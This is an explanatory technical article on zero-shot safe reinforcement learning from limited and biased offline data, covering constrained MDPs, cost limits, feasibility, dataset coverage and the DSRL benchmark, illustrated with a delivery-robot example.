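# Zero-shot safe control from limited and biased offline data

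## The goal: one safe policy for constraints named after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, which marks events to avoid, such as a collision or speeding. Zero-shot safe control from offline data aims to train one decision rule on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and then have it obey safety constraints specified only after training, with no further learning. The recordings usually cover some situations thinly and reflect the habits of whoever or whatever produced them.

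Researchers pursue this goal because safety requirements vary and training is slow and expensive. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that needs different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded urban area. Stricter limits generally mean more cautious behaviour and less reward, so a single fixed limit would make the car either waste time on the highway or drive dangerously in town.

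### Rewards, costs and the cost limit

At each step, the agent (the learning program) observes a state, which for a robot might be its position, speed and surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward and a cost, both numbers. A policy is the rule that maps the current state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions, rewards and costs is a trajectory, written τ. The cost is usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, which makes an episode's total cost its number of violations.

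Researchers formalise the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the form that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, the task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Here R(τ) and C(τ) are the total reward and total cost of a trajectory, E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, and κ is the cost limit. Some papers use a discount factor to weight later costs less and apply the limit to the discounted sum, but the structure is the same. Staying well below κ does not improve the objective. With a limit of 10, a policy with an average cost of 3 is no better than one with an average cost of 10 if both earn the same reward.

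### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer by one of three routes. Its cost is the number of seconds it spends in a crowd of pedestrians. Route A is fast and crowded, route C is slow and nearly empty, and route B is in between on both speed and crowding.

| Route | Reward | Cost | Reward − 0.1 × cost | Reward − 0.2 × cost | Reward − 0.4 × cost |
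|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 7.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| B | 7 | 12 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The last three columns show the standard way of solving a CMDP, which is to put a price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and it turns the constrained problem into

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[R(τ)] − λ (E[C(τ)] − κ)

Training alternates between learning a policy and adjusting λ. With λ fixed, the agent learns an ordinary policy for a single score, reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm then compares the policy's cost with κ, raising λ if the cost is above κ and lowering it if the cost is below. In the table, the best route is A at λ = 0.1, B at λ = 0.2 and C at λ = 0.4. A and B tie at λ = 1/6, and B and C tie at λ = 0.3.

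Now let the limit κ be 15. Route A exceeds it, and route B stays 3 units below it. The best policy takes A on one trip in six and B on the other five. Its average cost is (30 + 5 × 12)/6 = 15 and its average reward is (10 + 5 × 7)/6 = 7.5. The multiplier λ for this limit is 1/6, at which both routes score 5, so λ alone does not determine the policy, and the limit is needed to fix the proportions. If λ drifts slightly back and forth across 1/6 during training, the policy will flip between always taking A, at twice the permitted cost, and always taking B.

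If the operator later tightens the limit to 5, the best policy takes route B on three trips in ten and C on the rest, for a reward of 4.9. The robot trained for 15 would still reach 15, three times the new limit. If the operator loosens the limit to 30, the best policy always takes route A and earns 10, while the old policy earns 2.5 less per trip. A policy trained for one limit is therefore unsafe under a tighter limit and earns less than it could under a looser one.

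Liu and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix by varying κ during training, because a changing limit can make the multiplier unstable and the learning diverge. Practitioners therefore fix the limit before training and train again when it changes. Another option is to train a separate policy for each limit and switch among them, but Yao and colleagues, whose agents learn by interaction, think this needs too much data. They instead look for one policy π(a | s, κ) that takes the limit as an input and is optimal for every κ in a given set. For the delivery robot, such a policy is easy to write down. For limits between 2 and 12, it takes B with probability (κ − 2)/10 and otherwise C. For limits between 12 and 30, it takes A with probability (κ − 12)/18 and otherwise B. In a real task, nobody knows the routes, rewards or costs in advance, so the policy has to be learned from data.

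### Average limits, hard limits and feasible states

A limit on the average allows bad individual trips. At κ = 15 the robot incurs a cost of 30 on one trip in six and still satisfies the CMDP. That is acceptable for battery wear or fuel, but may well not be for collisions. A hard constraint allows no violations at any step of any episode. In *FOSP*, a method for robots that steer by camera, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) call the averaged version a soft constraint. They argue that it always leaves some chance of violation, and that this chance grows when the agent learns from recordings, because costs are then harder to estimate.

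An intermediate option is to limit the cost of each episode separately. If every trip must have a cost of at most 15, route A is ruled out and the best policy is to always take route B. This earns 7, compared with 7.5 for the mixture, so ruling out trips over the limit lowers the reward by 0.5. Under a hard constraint the robot has no solution, since even route C has a cost of 2.

Whether an agent can meet a constraint also depends on its current state. A feasible state is one from which some policy can still satisfy the constraint. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) first develops this idea for constraints that allow no violations. It calls a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation, and persistently safe otherwise. A ship that is about to hit a pier and can no longer stop or turn away is in an unrecoverable state, even though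 it has not hit anything yet. The test for persistent safety uses a function h(s) that is zero or less when state s is safe. Each policy has a highest value of h along the path that follows from s, and s is persistently safe if the smallest of these highest values is zero or less.

They then extend this from zero violations to any remaining budget. Let V(s) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s. The state is feasible for a budget δ if V(s) ≤ δ. An action is admissible in that state if its own cost plus the lowest expected cost afterward is also at most δ. V is 2 at the depot, so the depot is feasible only for budgets of 2 or more. Suppose route A has no exits. A robot that has just turned into it faces a cost of 30 whatever it does next, so it has left the feasible set for every budget below 30, even though it has not yet met a pedestrian. A budget of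 zero gives the hard case again. Cao and colleagues use that version, so their feasible set contains the states whose expected future cost is zero. Outside the set, their policy tries to violate the constraint as little as possible and to get back in.

V depends on the cost function and how the environment behaves, but not on the reward or δ. Brahmanage and Kumar use this to estimate the safe actions separately from maximizing reward, so they don't have to alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier.

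### Learning from records alone

Reinforcement learning normally proceeds by trial and error, which is a problem for safety because an agent that learns the consequences of violations by committing them has already done the harm. Liu and colleagues point out that most deep safe reinforcement learning focuses on safety after training and ignores violations during training. Engineers can use a correction system or have a person block unsafe actions, but the agent needs so many trials that this becomes expensive.

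In offline reinforcement learning, the learner runs no trials. It receives a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. One or more behaviour policies, such as human drivers or an older controller, produced the records, and the learner usually does not know what those policies were.

Brahmanage and Kumar illustrate the appeal with shipping in the Singapore Strait. Vessels there share narrow lanes, anchorages and waters close to land, and must keep adjusting their speed and heading to avoid restricted zones and other ships. Letting an agent learn there by trial and error would risk real collisions. However, the ships' automatic identification systems produce large numbers of position reports, which record speeds, headings and encounters. Brahmanage and Kumar train agents on such historical tracks, but the agents cannot check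 what would have happened if a captain had acted differently.

### What can be new about a constraint

Researchers who say that a policy adapts to new constraints without further training may mean any of three kinds of constraint, from easiest to hardest: a new limit on a known cost, a new combination of limits on several known costs, or a cost function that was absent from training.

The mildest change is a new limit κ on the same cost function as in the dataset, as when the operator of the delivery robot lowers the limit from 15 to 5. Liu and colleagues aim for a policy that works for any κ between the lowest and highest total cost of any trajectory in the dataset. A limit inside that range requires interpolation, because the dataset has episodes with total costs above and below it, while a limit outside the range requires extrapolation.

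Liu and colleagues tested their Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes the limit as an input, on limits inside and above the range of costs in the dataset. Inside the range, the robot's actual cost followed the limit closely. Once the limit passed the highest cost in the dataset, the robot's cost levelled off and stayed within the limit. A simpler baseline, which imitates the recorded actions with the limit attached to the state, did worse above the range. Its cost rose sharply on a task with a simulated racing car, and its reward fell sharply on other tasks. Liu and colleagues describe extrapolation only to looser limits, however, which is easier. If the recorded trips cost between 2 and 30 and the operator allows 40, the robot can act as if the limit were 30 and remain safe. If the operator allows only 1, the robot would have to keep its cost below that of every recorded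 trip.

The theory also covers only limits inside the range. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their value estimates for limits that the agent never trained on, provided that these limits lie within a fixed interval and the training limits divide that interval evenly. The bound tightens as the number of training limits grows. The proof relies on the assumptions that the dependence of the value estimates on the limit separates out as a linear factor and that a polynomial approximates this dependence well.

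When there are several cost functions, each with its own limit, the combination of limits can be new. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated robots that must stay within a boundary or avoid collisions, keep below a maximum speed and, in the harder tasks, keep above a minimum speed. The dataset includes every cost, and each limit may even lie within the range of that cost in the data, but there may be no episode that satisfies all the limits together. For example, the delivery robot might have records of quiet trips and of uncrowded trips, but none of trips that were both quiet and uncrowded.

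Ni and colleagues measure how far a new combination of limits lies from the nearest one in the training region by the root-mean-square relative change in the limits. They classify changes of up to 5% as slight, up to 10% as moderate and up to 15% as severe. Even the severe changes are small, since with three limits they can move any one limit by at most about 26%. The comparison across nine tasks uses only slight changes, yet a version of the Constrained Decision Transformer that they adapted to several limits broke at least one limit on every task. Its worst cost averaged 1.85 times the corresponding limit. Their own method averaged 0.97 and stayed within the limits on every task, with a slightly lower reward (82.4 against 85.2 on a scale of 100).

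Novelty explains only part of that failure, since the adapted transformer already struggled with combinations that appear in the dataset. On the three tasks in which a robot drives or flies in a circle, its worst cost averages about 1.35 times the limit for familiar combinations and 1.98 times the limit for new ones. Meeting several limits at once is already hard, and a small change in them makes it noticeably harder.

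In a further experiment, Ni and colleagues deleted from the data every trajectory that met all the target limits. Their method again stayed within the limits on all twelve tasks, and the adapted transformer did so on one. This test is harder than a 5% shift because the agent has to learn safe behaviour by combining parts of episodes that each broke at least one limit. All of these figures are averages from simulation, reported by the method's developers.

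A policy that takes a cost limit κ as input cannot adapt to a new cost function. Suppose the city decides, after training, that delivery robots must keep away from a school. The dataset doesn't record closeness to the school as a cost, and no value of κ on the old cost expresses the new rule. Route C, the safest under the old cost, might even run past the school gate. To handle a new cost function, the policy needs a way to predict which states it will visit, so that people can assign costs to those states afterwards. Forward-backward representations, a pair of learned functions whose product approximates such predictions, are an attempt at this. With a new cost function, the dataset needs to contain the places the function penalizes and ways of avoiding them, and the range of past total costs no longer matters.

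Most published claims of zero-shot adaptation in offline safe reinforcement learning concern a new limit on a known cost. The zero-shot experiments in *GAS* (2026) run one trained policy under a series of thresholds. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mainly compares its method with the Constrained Decision Transformer, because the other baselines would need retraining for each threshold. The diffusion planner in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adapts to changing cost limits. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the same kind of adaptation and reports that most earlier offline methods tie the policy to one limit chosen before training. Brahmanage and Kumar, who test on the standard benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), claim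 that their method generalises to any budget. They also extend its formulation to several costs, but each cost still has to be in the data. Ni and colleagues motivate their own work by observing that existing methods mainly handle changes of threshold under a single constraint.

### What does not count as zero-shot

The term has a fairly strict meaning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as generalising with "zero practice shots" and contrasts it with transfer learning and meta-learning, which may allow the agent several episodes to adjust to the new setting. It also distinguishes changes in the reward function from changes in the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. The three grades above all change what is required of the agent, while the streets, the pedestrians and the robot's motors stay the same.

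Retraining for each new limit therefore does not qualify, however quick it is. Fine-tuning on new data does not qualify either. Cao and colleagues, for example, improve an offline policy through a few online trials in unseen scenes with safety constraints. The definition also excludes adaptation through interaction, even when the network's parameters stay fixed. The agent in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is excluded because it gets better at a new task by conditioning on its own earlier episodes in that task, which count as practice.

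The policy may react to what happens within a single episode. If the delivery robot starts with a limit of 15 and has used 9 by the halfway point, it may choose the rest of its path based on the remaining 6. The Constrained Decision Transformer does this by subtracting each cost from the remaining allowance as it occurs. This only requires keeping track of costs, so the robot can do it on its first trip.

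## Why limited and skewed data makes safety hard to learn

A delivery robot can count the safety costs it has already incurred, but it has to predict future costs. A robot that learns on the street can check its predictions by acting on them, while one that learns offline has only the dataset.

### Actions that the records do not show

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They train it by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to update another:

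Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset rarely or never includes for that state. The neural network returns a number for those actions too, but training has few or no records to correct it.

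Taking the maximum of such estimates favours overestimates. Suppose the best recorded action at a junction is worth 7, and the robot could also take four unrecorded actions, each truly worth 5. If the network's error on each is independently +3 or −3 with equal chance, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of the four is estimated at 8. The learner then prefers that action to the one worth 7. Later updates pass the overestimate back to the states that lead to the junction, and then to earlier ones. A robot learning on the street would try the action, receive 5 and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot.

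The learner estimates cost with the same kind of update, but the errors are harder to predict. If it picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, it tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated. If it picks by reward alone, it may overestimate or underestimate the cost. Most constrained methods score actions by reward minus λ times cost, which favours actions whose reward is overestimated and whose cost is underestimated.

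The usual remedy is conservatism, which lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions and raises their estimated cost. It is hard to choose how much to raise the cost, because the learner compares the raised estimate with a fixed limit.

### A biased cost estimate against a fixed limit

Liu and colleagues argue that bias in cost estimates does more harm than bias in reward estimates. If every policy's estimated reward is too low by 2, or if all the estimates are multiplied by the same positive number, the best policy still ranks first. The cost estimate, however, has to be right in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares it with the cost limit κ.

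If a policy has a true cost of 16, an estimated cost of 14 and a limit of 15, it breaks the limit, but the algorithm computes one unit of slack and lowers the multiplier λ, which pushes the policy towards even more cost. The adjustment stops when the estimate reaches 15, at a true cost of 17. On the delivery routes, the robot would then take the crowded route A on 5 trips in 18 instead of 3 in 18, and its reward would rise from 7.5 to 7.83, so the error would look like an improvement if only reward were measured. If the estimate were 2 too high instead, the robot would settle at a true cost of 13 and a reward of 7.17, which is safe but needlessly cautious.

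The same bias matters more under a tight limit. Underestimating cost by 2 leads to a 13% overshoot when the limit is 15 and a 40% overshoot when it is 5. A policy that has to work under many limits therefore needs its most accurate cost estimates for the strictest limits.

Errors in reward estimates for out-of-distribution actions differ from action to action, so they can change how policies rank. A bias that is the same for all policies would leave the ranking unchanged. Cost estimates have the same ranking problem, and because they are also compared with a limit, even a uniform bias can make an unsafe policy appear safe.

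Liu and colleagues tested four offline methods that train against a fixed limit on five simulated robot tasks, and none met the limit on every task. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which uses conservative value estimates, was too cautious on three tasks, where its cost was at most 14% of the limit. On the two hardest tasks, which used a simulated drone, its cost was 4.3 and 9.7 times the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar split on more tasks, even with a separate CPQ model trained for each limit. CPQ's cost averaged 1.7 times the limit over 17 simulated robot tasks. Over nine simulated driving tasks, it averaged 6% of the limit, and the average reward was slightly below that of the worst recorded trajectory. These results fit the argument about bias, but CPQ could also have failed for other reasons. Both comparisons also come from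 developers of rival methods.

### How tempting a dataset is

Datasets for the same task can differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues describe this with two functions of a dataset T and a limit κ. The Pareto frontier function, PF, is the best reward among trajectories that respect the limit, and the inverse Pareto frontier function, IPF, is the best reward among trajectories at or beyond it:

PF(κ, T) = largest R(τ) over trajectories τ in T with C(τ) ≤ κ

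IPF(κ, T) = largest R(τ) over trajectories τ in T with C(τ) ≥ κ

A dataset is ε-reducible with respect to κ if PF(κ, T) = IPF(κ, T) + ε. If ε is negative, the highest-reward trajectory in the dataset breaks the limit, so a learner that only maximizes reward will probably become unsafe. If ε is positive, the highest-reward trajectory is also safe, and the problem reduces to ordinary offline reinforcement learning, hence the name.

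Suppose the robot's records contain routes A, B and C, with rewards of 10, 7 and 4 and costs of 30, 12 and 2. At a cost limit of κ = 15, the best safe trip is route B, so PF = 7. The best trip at or beyond the limit is route A, so IPF = 10 and ε = −3. Without the trips on route B, PF drops to 4 and ε to −6. If instead route A were slow as well as crowded and earned only 6, ε would be +1, and a robot that ignored cost would choose the safe route B.

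ε depends on the limit κ as well as on the records. On the full route data, tightening κ from 15 to 5 lowers ε from −3 to −6. In general, raising κ never lowers PF or raises IPF, so tightening it never raises ε. A policy that must work across a range of limits therefore faces a range of ε values.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that the optimal policy is harder to find when ε is smaller. They tested this on two tasks where a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated drone have to move fast without leaving a corridor or exceeding a speed limit. For each task they made a reduced dataset by deleting trajectories that broke the limit and earned more than the trajectories exactly at the limit. This raised ε, measured as a share of the highest reward in the data, from −0.04 to 0.19 for the four-legged robot and from −0.28 to 0.10 for the drone. They then trained three standard offline algorithms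 that ignore cost.

| Algorithm | Cost, full data | Cost, reduced data | Reward, full data | Reward, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 3.58 | 0.97 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| BCQ | 4.20 | 0.85 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| BEAR | 1.08 | 0.28 | 66.6 | 58.7 |

Costs are given as multiples of the limit, rewards are on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, and all figures are averages over the two tasks. Five of the six combinations of algorithm and task exceeded the cost limit on the full data, while two did on the reduced data, by 3% and 19%.

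This gives the conjecture only limited support. An algorithm that copies high-reward behaviour becomes safer almost by construction once the data no longer contains dangerous high-reward behaviour. The experiment compares only two values of ε per task, and it measures whether the policies are safe, while the conjecture is about finding the optimum. It also leaves open how ε affects algorithms that do take cost into account.

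Liu and colleagues compare ε only between datasets for the same task, and they assume that the data are clean and that some policy can reliably reproduce each trajectory. Noisy records or a random environment break these assumptions. If route A happened to be empty on one trip and that trip cost 10, PF at κ = 15 would jump to 10 and ε would become 0, even though route A would be as crowded as usual the next day.

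Each of the two functions depends on a single best trajectory, so ε also ignores how often each behaviour occurs. A dataset with 800 trips on route A and 20 on route C has the same ε as one with 20 on A and 800 on C, even though the two are very different to learn from.

### Four ways in which a dataset can fall short

Suppose the robot's dataset contains 1,000 trips, with 800 on route A, 180 on route B and 20 on route C. Under a safety limit of 30, every trip is safe. Under a limit of 15, only the trips on routes B and C are safe (20%), and under a limit of 5, only those on route C are (2%). Whether the dataset is mostly unsafe therefore depends on the limit the operator chooses later.

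The simplest problem is too little data. If a policy's cost varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 10, an average over 25 trips has a typical error of 10/√25 = 2, so a true cost of 16 could be estimated as 14. Cutting the error to 1 takes 100 trips. This error is random, so more records of the same kind reduce it.

More records of the same kind do not help if most of them are unsafe. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports results for behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, on three groups of benchmark tasks. Cloning the whole dataset gave average costs of 3.4, 3.4 and 2.1 times the limit. Cloning only the safe trajectories reduced these to 0.74, 0.82 and 0.58, but it also lowered the average reward from 0.55 to 0.40, from 0.64 to 0.52 and from 0.42 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded trajectory and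 1 is the best. Filtering removes unsafe data but leaves less to learn from. At a limit of 5, the robot would have 20 of its 1,000 trips left. OASIS is an attempt to avoid this problem by using a diffusion model to shift the data towards low cost and high reward.

A dataset can also be mostly low-reward, with many cautious or clumsy trips and few that are both safe and fast. A policy trained on such data is not always safe. In one experiment in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the training data lacked the 40% of trajectories with the highest reward. On a task with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the cost of the Constrained Decision Transformer rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit, and its reward fell from 0.97 to 0.86. On a task with a hopping robot, its reward fell from 0.61 to 0.27, and its cost tripled but stayed below the limit. Its results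 on a task with a two-legged walking robot hardly changed. Cost may rise because operators request high reward and low cost together, and few or no remaining trajectories show both.

A further test kept only the trajectories with the highest and lowest rewards, which made the data scarcer and more skewed. With the top and bottom 20%, the transformer's cost on the hopping task was 1.5 times the limit. With the top and bottom 10%, it fell back to 0.27 times the limit, despite the smaller dataset. On the running task, the cost never exceeded a tenth of the limit. Poor data seems to make results erratic on some tasks and do little harm on others, so a good result on one poor dataset is weak evidence about results on another.

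The last defect is that the records contain almost no violations, which happens when the people who collect the data are careful. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that an operator stops whenever they come close to an obstacle. The recording ends before anything has gone wrong, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. The robot has reached an unrecoverable state, which Xue and colleagues call safe-but-infeasible as long as no violation has happened.

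A learner cannot recognise these states if it never sees where they lead. The mathematics makes this plain. Xue and colleagues use the same kind of function h(s) as the test for persistent safety, positive only in unsafe states. The learner estimates the highest h still ahead if it acts as safely as possible:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), smallest Q_h(s′, a′) over a′}

A state is infeasible if this estimate is positive for every action. Let h be +1 in unsafe states and −1 in safe ones, and let γ be 0.9. One step before an unavoidable crash, a robot's estimate is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Two steps before, it is 0.62, and it stays positive up to six steps before the crash. A recorded violation therefore marks the states leading up to it as infeasible, and a γ closer to 1 extends this to earlier states.

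Without the crash in the records, every h in the data is −1, and the equation gives 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1 for every recorded step. All the states look equally safe, including the one in which the operator hit the stop button. An ordinary cost function fails in the same way, because a learner trained only on costs of 0 will predict 0 everywhere.

ε-reducibility gives no warning of this defect. If no trajectory reaches the limit, IPF is a maximum over an empty set and ε has no value. The deletions in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also moved the data in this direction, since they removed violations. Xue and colleagues make up for the missing violations with outside knowledge, and their method, PROCO, generates artificial ones from a written description of the constraint.

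### Requesting an outcome that the records rarely contain

Sequence models such as the Constrained Decision Transformer can do without bootstrapping. They learn to predict the recorded action from the state, the reward still to be collected and the cost still to be spent, and the operator then requests an outcome, such as a reward of 4 at a cost of 2. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the resulting policy is

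π(a | s) = β(a | s) × P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

where β is the behaviour policy and P(outcome | s) is the share of recorded trajectories from s that end with the requested reward and cost. In effect, the model selects the records with the right outcome and copies them. For the request above, only the trips on route C match. The behaviour policy takes route C with probability 0.02, route C always produces the outcome, and the share of matching trips is 0.02, so the new policy takes route C with probability 0.02 × 1/0.02 = 1. It delivers exactly what the operator asked for, although 98% of the records show something else.

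This works because the example has no randomness. Suppose instead that the street happens to be empty on one in 40 trips on route A, giving a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, and that the operator requests that outcome. Of the 800 trips on route A, 20 match, which is again 2% of the dataset. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.025/0.02 = 1, so the policy always takes route A. Its average cost is 29.3 rather than the requested 2, because the policy can choose the route but can't control whether the street is empty.

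*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains a bound that combines the two effects. Let α be the smallest share of trajectories with the requested outcome from any starting state. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, and let p be the largest probability, at any step, that the reward, cost or next state departs from a fixed deterministic rule. Then

requested reward − average reward achieved ≤ K × p × (1/α + 2) × H²

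for some constant K. The theorem gives the same expression for cost. It also assumes that the request is consistent from step to step, so that the remaining targets always shrink by the reward and cost just received.

The factor in brackets is 52 if α is 2%, 7 if α is 20%, and 3 if every trajectory has the requested outcome. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps, the reward is at most 1 per step, and K is 1, the value the proof gives. If α is 2% and the environment departs from its deterministic rule once in 1,000 steps, the bound is 520. The total reward cannot exceed 100, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing. At the same α, it guarantees a shortfall of at most 10 only if the environment departs from the rule no more than once in 52,000 steps. If α is 20%, the limit is once in 7,000 steps.

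This is a worst-case bound, and a policy may do much better. When p = 0, the bound is zero for any positive α, which agrees with the route C example. The bound assumes unlimited data, so having only 20 matching trips in a real dataset of 1,000 adds further error. It also requires reward and cost to match exactly, which almost never happens when rewards are continuous.

As printed, the theorem limits how far the achieved cost can fall below the requested cost, but for safety, an operator wants to know how far it can exceed the request. The proof uses absolute differences at the key steps, so a similar bound probably holds in that direction too. The stated bound motivates RCDT, an algorithm that gives more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost.

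### How much data would be enough

An agent can prepare for unknown constraints by exploring its whole environment first. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) builds on reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores before it is told what counts as good or bad. The agent favors states and actions it has rarely tried, so it learns how the environment responds everywhere it can reach. It then receives the reward and cost signals for the recorded steps, along with the constraint, which can be any convex condition on the expected totals of those signals.

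The method then works much like the adjustment of the multiplier λ, with one weight for each signal. In each round, the algorithm uses what it learned during exploration to compute the best policy for the current weights. It runs this policy for one episode to measure the totals, then shifts the weights to correct any violation. In each episode, the final policy follows one policy chosen at random from all the rounds.

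With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, d signals and a tolerated error η, the number of episodes needed for exploration grows in proportion to

min(d, S) × H⁴ × S × A / η²

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as η shrinks. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the data. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, one signal and a tolerated error of 2, the expression comes to 1.6 million episodes. The rounds after the constraint is known need about H²/η² = 100 episodes, again before constants and logarithms. Almost all the effort goes into exploration, which the agent does once for all later constraints.

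This shows that broad coverage is enough to handle constraints named afterwards, but it does not show how to achieve safety offline, because the agent chooses its own data. Since the agent does not yet know what is dangerous, it will explore dangerous states like any others. It also needs those extra episodes after the constraint is named, so it is not zero-shot.

Offline theory asks for much less coverage, but for one constraint at a time. Its central quantity is the concentrability coefficient. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define it for a policy π as

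C^π = largest value of μ^π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a) over all states and actions

where μ^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that π spends taking action a in state s, and μ_D(s, a) is the share of the dataset with that state and action. A coefficient of 10 means that the policy does something ten times as often as the records show it. If the policy does something that the records never show, the coefficient is infinite.

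Without constraints, a dataset that covers one optimal policy can be enough. The learner uses pessimistic estimates for everything else, and underrating a poor policy does no harm. With constraints, the algorithm must know the cost of its current policy to adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the dataset may barely cover some of the policies it holds on the way to the optimum. A wrong cost estimate for one of these policies moves λ in the wrong direction. Methods of this kind therefore tend to need data that cover all the intermediate policies. According to Ko and colleagues, the algorithm in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an example. Its data requirement grows with a concentrability measure and with 1/η².

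Later work removes much of this requirement. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) presents a computationally efficient algorithm for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It needs on the order of 1/η² samples under partial coverage. Ko and colleagues reach the same rate with more general function classes, assuming the dataset covers one optimal policy.

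Ko and colleagues optimise over the shares μ directly. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these shares, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program. They write each share as a weight times the corresponding share of the dataset, which turns the totals into weighted averages over the records. The optimisation therefore doesn't need to evaluate behaviour that is missing from the records.

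The optimisation can still settle on a false solution even when the function classes contain the right one, so the guarantee needs a stronger assumption about those classes. Turning the weights back into a policy is also unreliable. Ko and colleagues construct an example with two states and two actions in which the weights are good enough to yield the optimal policy, yet the usual extraction step, applied to a finite sample, returns a worse policy with constant probability. Their algorithm avoids this step by optimising the policy directly.

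These guarantees apply to thresholds that the user sets before the optimisation. The robot's 1,000 trips show what changes when the limit is not fixed in advance. The best policy at each limit has the following coefficient, counting only the choice of route at the depot.

| Limit κ | Best policy | Share of these routes in the data | Concentrability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A always | A 80% | 1.25 |
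| 15 | A 1/6, B 5/6 | A 80%, B 18% | 4.6 |
| 5 | B 30%, C 70% | B 18%, C 2% | 35 |

The same dataset is nearly ideal for a limit of 30 and poor for a limit of 5. If cautious drivers had produced the records, the dataset would be better for 5 than for 30. Learning one policy for all three limits requires data that cover the best behaviour at each limit, and the worst-covered limit determines how much data that takes.

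Until the cost function is specified, we can't tell which policies the data must cover. In the school example, if all three routes pass the gate, the best policy may be a fourth route that appears in none of the 1,000 trips. That route's coefficient is infinite, and would stay infinite after another million trips on routes A, B and C.

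## How the trade-off between reward and cost is scored

To compare two methods, researchers need common data, common cost limits and a rule for weighing reward against cost. Most work on offline safe reinforcement learning takes all of these from the DSRL benchmark. Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and published a revised journal version under the same title (2024). Largely the same group developed the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), one of the methods compared in the benchmark.

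### What DSRL contains

DSRL has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recorded trajectories from three simulators. In some SafetyGymnasium tasks, a small robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles while avoiding hazards. In others, a walking or swimming robot moves forward under a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym has similar running and circling tasks with shorter episodes. MetaDrive simulates a car in traffic. Its cost adds up collisions, leaving the road and speeding, so a total of 10 could mean ten moments of speeding or several crashes.

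| Simulator | Tasks | Steps per episode | Trajectories per task | Highest recorded cost | Cost limits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 500 or 1,000 | 895 to 4,407 | 100 to 400 | 20, 40, 80 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 100 to 500 | 651 to 5,728 | 40 to 200 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 or 85 | 10, 20, 40 |

None of these limits exceeds the highest cost in the corresponding dataset, so the standard test doesn't measure extrapolation to looser limits. Some limits hardly constrain anything. In BulletSafetyGym's CarRun task, for example, the highest recorded cost is 40, so every trajectory satisfies the loosest limit.

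To produce the recordings, Liu and colleagues trained agents in the simulators with seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training, so that the agents behaved cautiously at some points and recklessly at others. They also kept the policies fairly random, because a policy that settles on one behaviour too early stops exploring and can't adjust when the limit changes. For MetaDrive, they used a standard rule-based driver model and varied how aggressively it drove.

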